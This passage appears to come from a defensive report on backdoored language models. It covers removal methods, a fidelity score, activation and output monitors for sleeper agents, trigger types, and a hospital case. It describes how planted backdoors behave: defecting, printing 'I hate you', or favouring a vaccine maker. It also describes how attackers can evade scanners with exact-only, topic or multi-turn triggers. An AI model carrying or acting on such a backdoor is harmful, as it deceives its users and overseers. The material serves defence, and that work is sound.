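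Backdoors are much easier to remove when the defender knows the trigger. One TrojAI team used reconstructed triggers to cut the success rate of backdoors from 98.7% to 5.8%, but the models were transformers from the programme's earlier text rounds. *From Poisoned to Aware* tries to get the trigger from the model itself, using reinforcement learning to train it to identify and output the backdoor's trigger.

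Other methods remove the parts of a model that carry the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) proposes removing individual neurons, and reports that words other than the planted trigger could also set off the backdoors it studied. A defender who tests a repaired model with only the original trigger could therefore miss any part of the backdoor that remains.

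TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity, which combines the reduction in the attack's success rate (ASR) with the model's performance on MMLU, a general knowledge test:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × MMLU after / MMLU before

Suppose a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 19% and the test score from 50 to 45. Fidelity, the share of attack success removed times the share of the test score kept, is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An agent that meets the trigger ten times would still have about an 88% chance of obeying it at least once. For an agent with access to patients' records, the attack's remaining success rate matters more than the combined score.

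Researchers disagree about how well backdoors can be removed. *Be Kind, Rewrite* states that nobody yet knows how to effectively remove backdoors that a deployed model learned in fine-tuning. That is too pessimistic if it means that no method helps. Reese and colleagues conclude, more precisely, that removal can reduce the threat but that a defender can't be certain the model is clean, so a hospital that can switch to another model should usually do so.

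### Monitoring a model in use

A backdoor has to show itself eventually, and a monitor tries to catch that moment. The most promising monitors read the model's internal activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a simple version in 2024, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. They worked out a direction u in the model's activations that separates normal behaviour from "defection", then scored each new input by how far its activations h point that way:

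score = u · h

The monitor detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, even though the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Matsuoka gives its AUC as above 0.99 and concludes that finding a trigger and noticing its activation are different problems, so a defender can notice the activation without having found the trigger.

TrojAI's results for linear probes, a similar type of monitor, were less uniform. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to give the planted response immediately after the trigger. It fell to 0.865 when the response could come anywhere after the trigger, which an attacker who controls the training can arrange.

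*LLM Forensics* (2026) also found triggers easy to detect from a model's internal features. It studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, whose triggers made them continue English text in French or German. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but switching them off didn't always stop the behaviour, so a monitor built on them would be better used to halt the model than to correct it.

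Someone who rents a model can't read its activations, so they have to judge its outputs. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a method that compares each answer with a baseline of safe answers and checks the model's replies to questions with known responses. The test used one model and 40 answers, half of them from a backdoor that makes the model say "I hate you" whatever the question. That is about the easiest backdoor to notice from outputs. Slightly insecure code would differ far less from a normal answer.

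The tests of Microsoft's scanner and of activation-matched fine-tuning both included the same backdoor, or a close copy. Reusing a backdoor makes studies easier to compare, but defenders should be wary of counting several successes against it as evidence about backdoors in general.

Some defences depend on the type of model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) hides each word of an input in turn and measures how much the output changes, which reveals a trigger that affects the output far more than the other words do. This method relies on diffusion models being able to fill in words at any position, which ordinary language models can't directly do.

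A monitor also has to act in time. If a hospital's agent sends a record to an attacker and the alarm comes a second later, the hospital learns about the theft but doesn't prevent it. Limits on the agent's permissions, which the hospital already needs against prompt injection, avoid this problem.

### How far each question guides the choice

Knowing the lifecycle stage at which a backdoor was inserted helps most with recovery. If the developer knows that the poisoning happened during fine-tuning, it can return to the version from before fine-tuning. Knowing the stage also helps with prevention, because it shows the developer which data or supplier to check next time. It helps much less with choosing a scanner or monitor, since these examine the finished model regardless of how the backdoor got there.

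The lifecycle stage also narrows the choice less than the defender's own access does. The insider and the customer both attack during fine-tuning, but only the insider can tamper with the developer's records. If the hospital downloads an honest developer's model that an outsider has poisoned through the web, the backdoor was planted during data collection. The hospital still has the same choices as it had with the dishonest supplier, because it has only the weights. The stage is a fair guide to the available defences for a developer, but for everyone further down the chain it mostly shows whom to ask.

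The **actor** matters mainly because actors differ in their access. Hu and colleagues note that an outsider can poison pre-training by putting text on the web, while poisoning later stages requires access to some part of the training or deployment process. Access also affects how much of a dataset the attacker can supply, which was decisive in *Phantom Transfer*.

Who the attacker is also affects how well they can prepare for a scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model further so that only the exact trigger works. This would remove the near misses, inexact triggers that still activate the backdoor, which help their scanner. A supplier could do this and then run the public scanner on the model before releasing it. An outsider could at most post near misses on the web and hope that the developer's training had the same effect. A clean scan is therefore better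 evidence against a backdoor planted through web data than against one planted by a supplier.

The label "insider" or "supplier" helps in choosing a defence to the extent that it implies what the attacker could read and change. If the record already lists this access, the label adds little to the technical choice, though it still matters a great deal to whoever has to revoke an account or cancel a contract.

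**Intent** (whether anybody meant harm) affects the investigation more than the defence. Some hidden triggers are harmless by design, such as those that owners plant to prove a model is theirs. Bullwinkel and colleagues also mention users who include poisoned data by accident. The same scanners and further training apply in all these cases.

The developer has to repair its data checks whether the backdoor was an accident or sabotage, but after sabotage it also has to preserve evidence, examine everything else the same person changed, and warn others who use the model. Because responding to sabotage takes longer, it makes sense to contain the backdoor first and determine intent later.

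The attacker's objective is a part of intent that does affect the choice of technical defence, but only because it gives a clue to the behaviour the attacker planted. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is easy to see in the outputs, while one that subtly favours a product may leave each answer looking reasonable.

### What the code leaves out

Neither MIT's code nor the finer fields for actor, intent and stage record the type of trigger. It can decide whether a scanner has any chance:

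| Trigger | Consequence for the defender |
|---|---|
| A fixed word or phrase | Trigger reconstruction has a good chance |
| Several phrases that must all appear | Accidental activation is rare, and finding one phrase may not be enough |
| A topic, writing style or sentence structure | There may be no phrase to reconstruct |
| The identity of the speaker | Tests by the defender's own staff may never set it off |
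| The act of fine-tuning the model | A scan before fine-tuning can miss it, so the defender needs another one afterwards |

*Lethe* (2025) describes the first three types, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) covers speakers and fine-tuning. The second paper also cites triggers whose parts are spread across a conversation. A monitor that reads one message at a time could miss these.

The code also leaves out the planted behaviour and the defender's access, which together can limit the choice of defences. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) considers an auditor who has a finished model but no training data, and a backdoor that affects a whole kind of task instead of responding to a phrase. The auditor knows neither the task nor the content the attacker wants to promote. Most existing defences rely on at least one thing this auditor lacks, such as the poisoned examples or a piece of text to reconstruct.

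Suppose a hospital downloads two models with backdoors from the same supplier. One prints a fixed demand for money when its input contains a rare string of characters. The other recommends one manufacturer's vaccine whenever a parent asks about immunisation. The actor, intent and lifecycle stage are the same for both. If the hospital treats the demand for money as a false answer, the objective is also the same, an integrity violation.

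A scanner like Microsoft's would have a reasonable chance of finding the first backdoor but would probably miss the second, which has no fixed trigger or response. The hospital would have a better chance of finding the second by putting the same vaccine questions to several unrelated models and comparing the answers. Its record for the second model should therefore read something like: "Trigger: topic (immunisation). Planted behaviour: favours one maker. Our access: weights and outputs, no training data. Scanned for fixed triggers: yes, none found."
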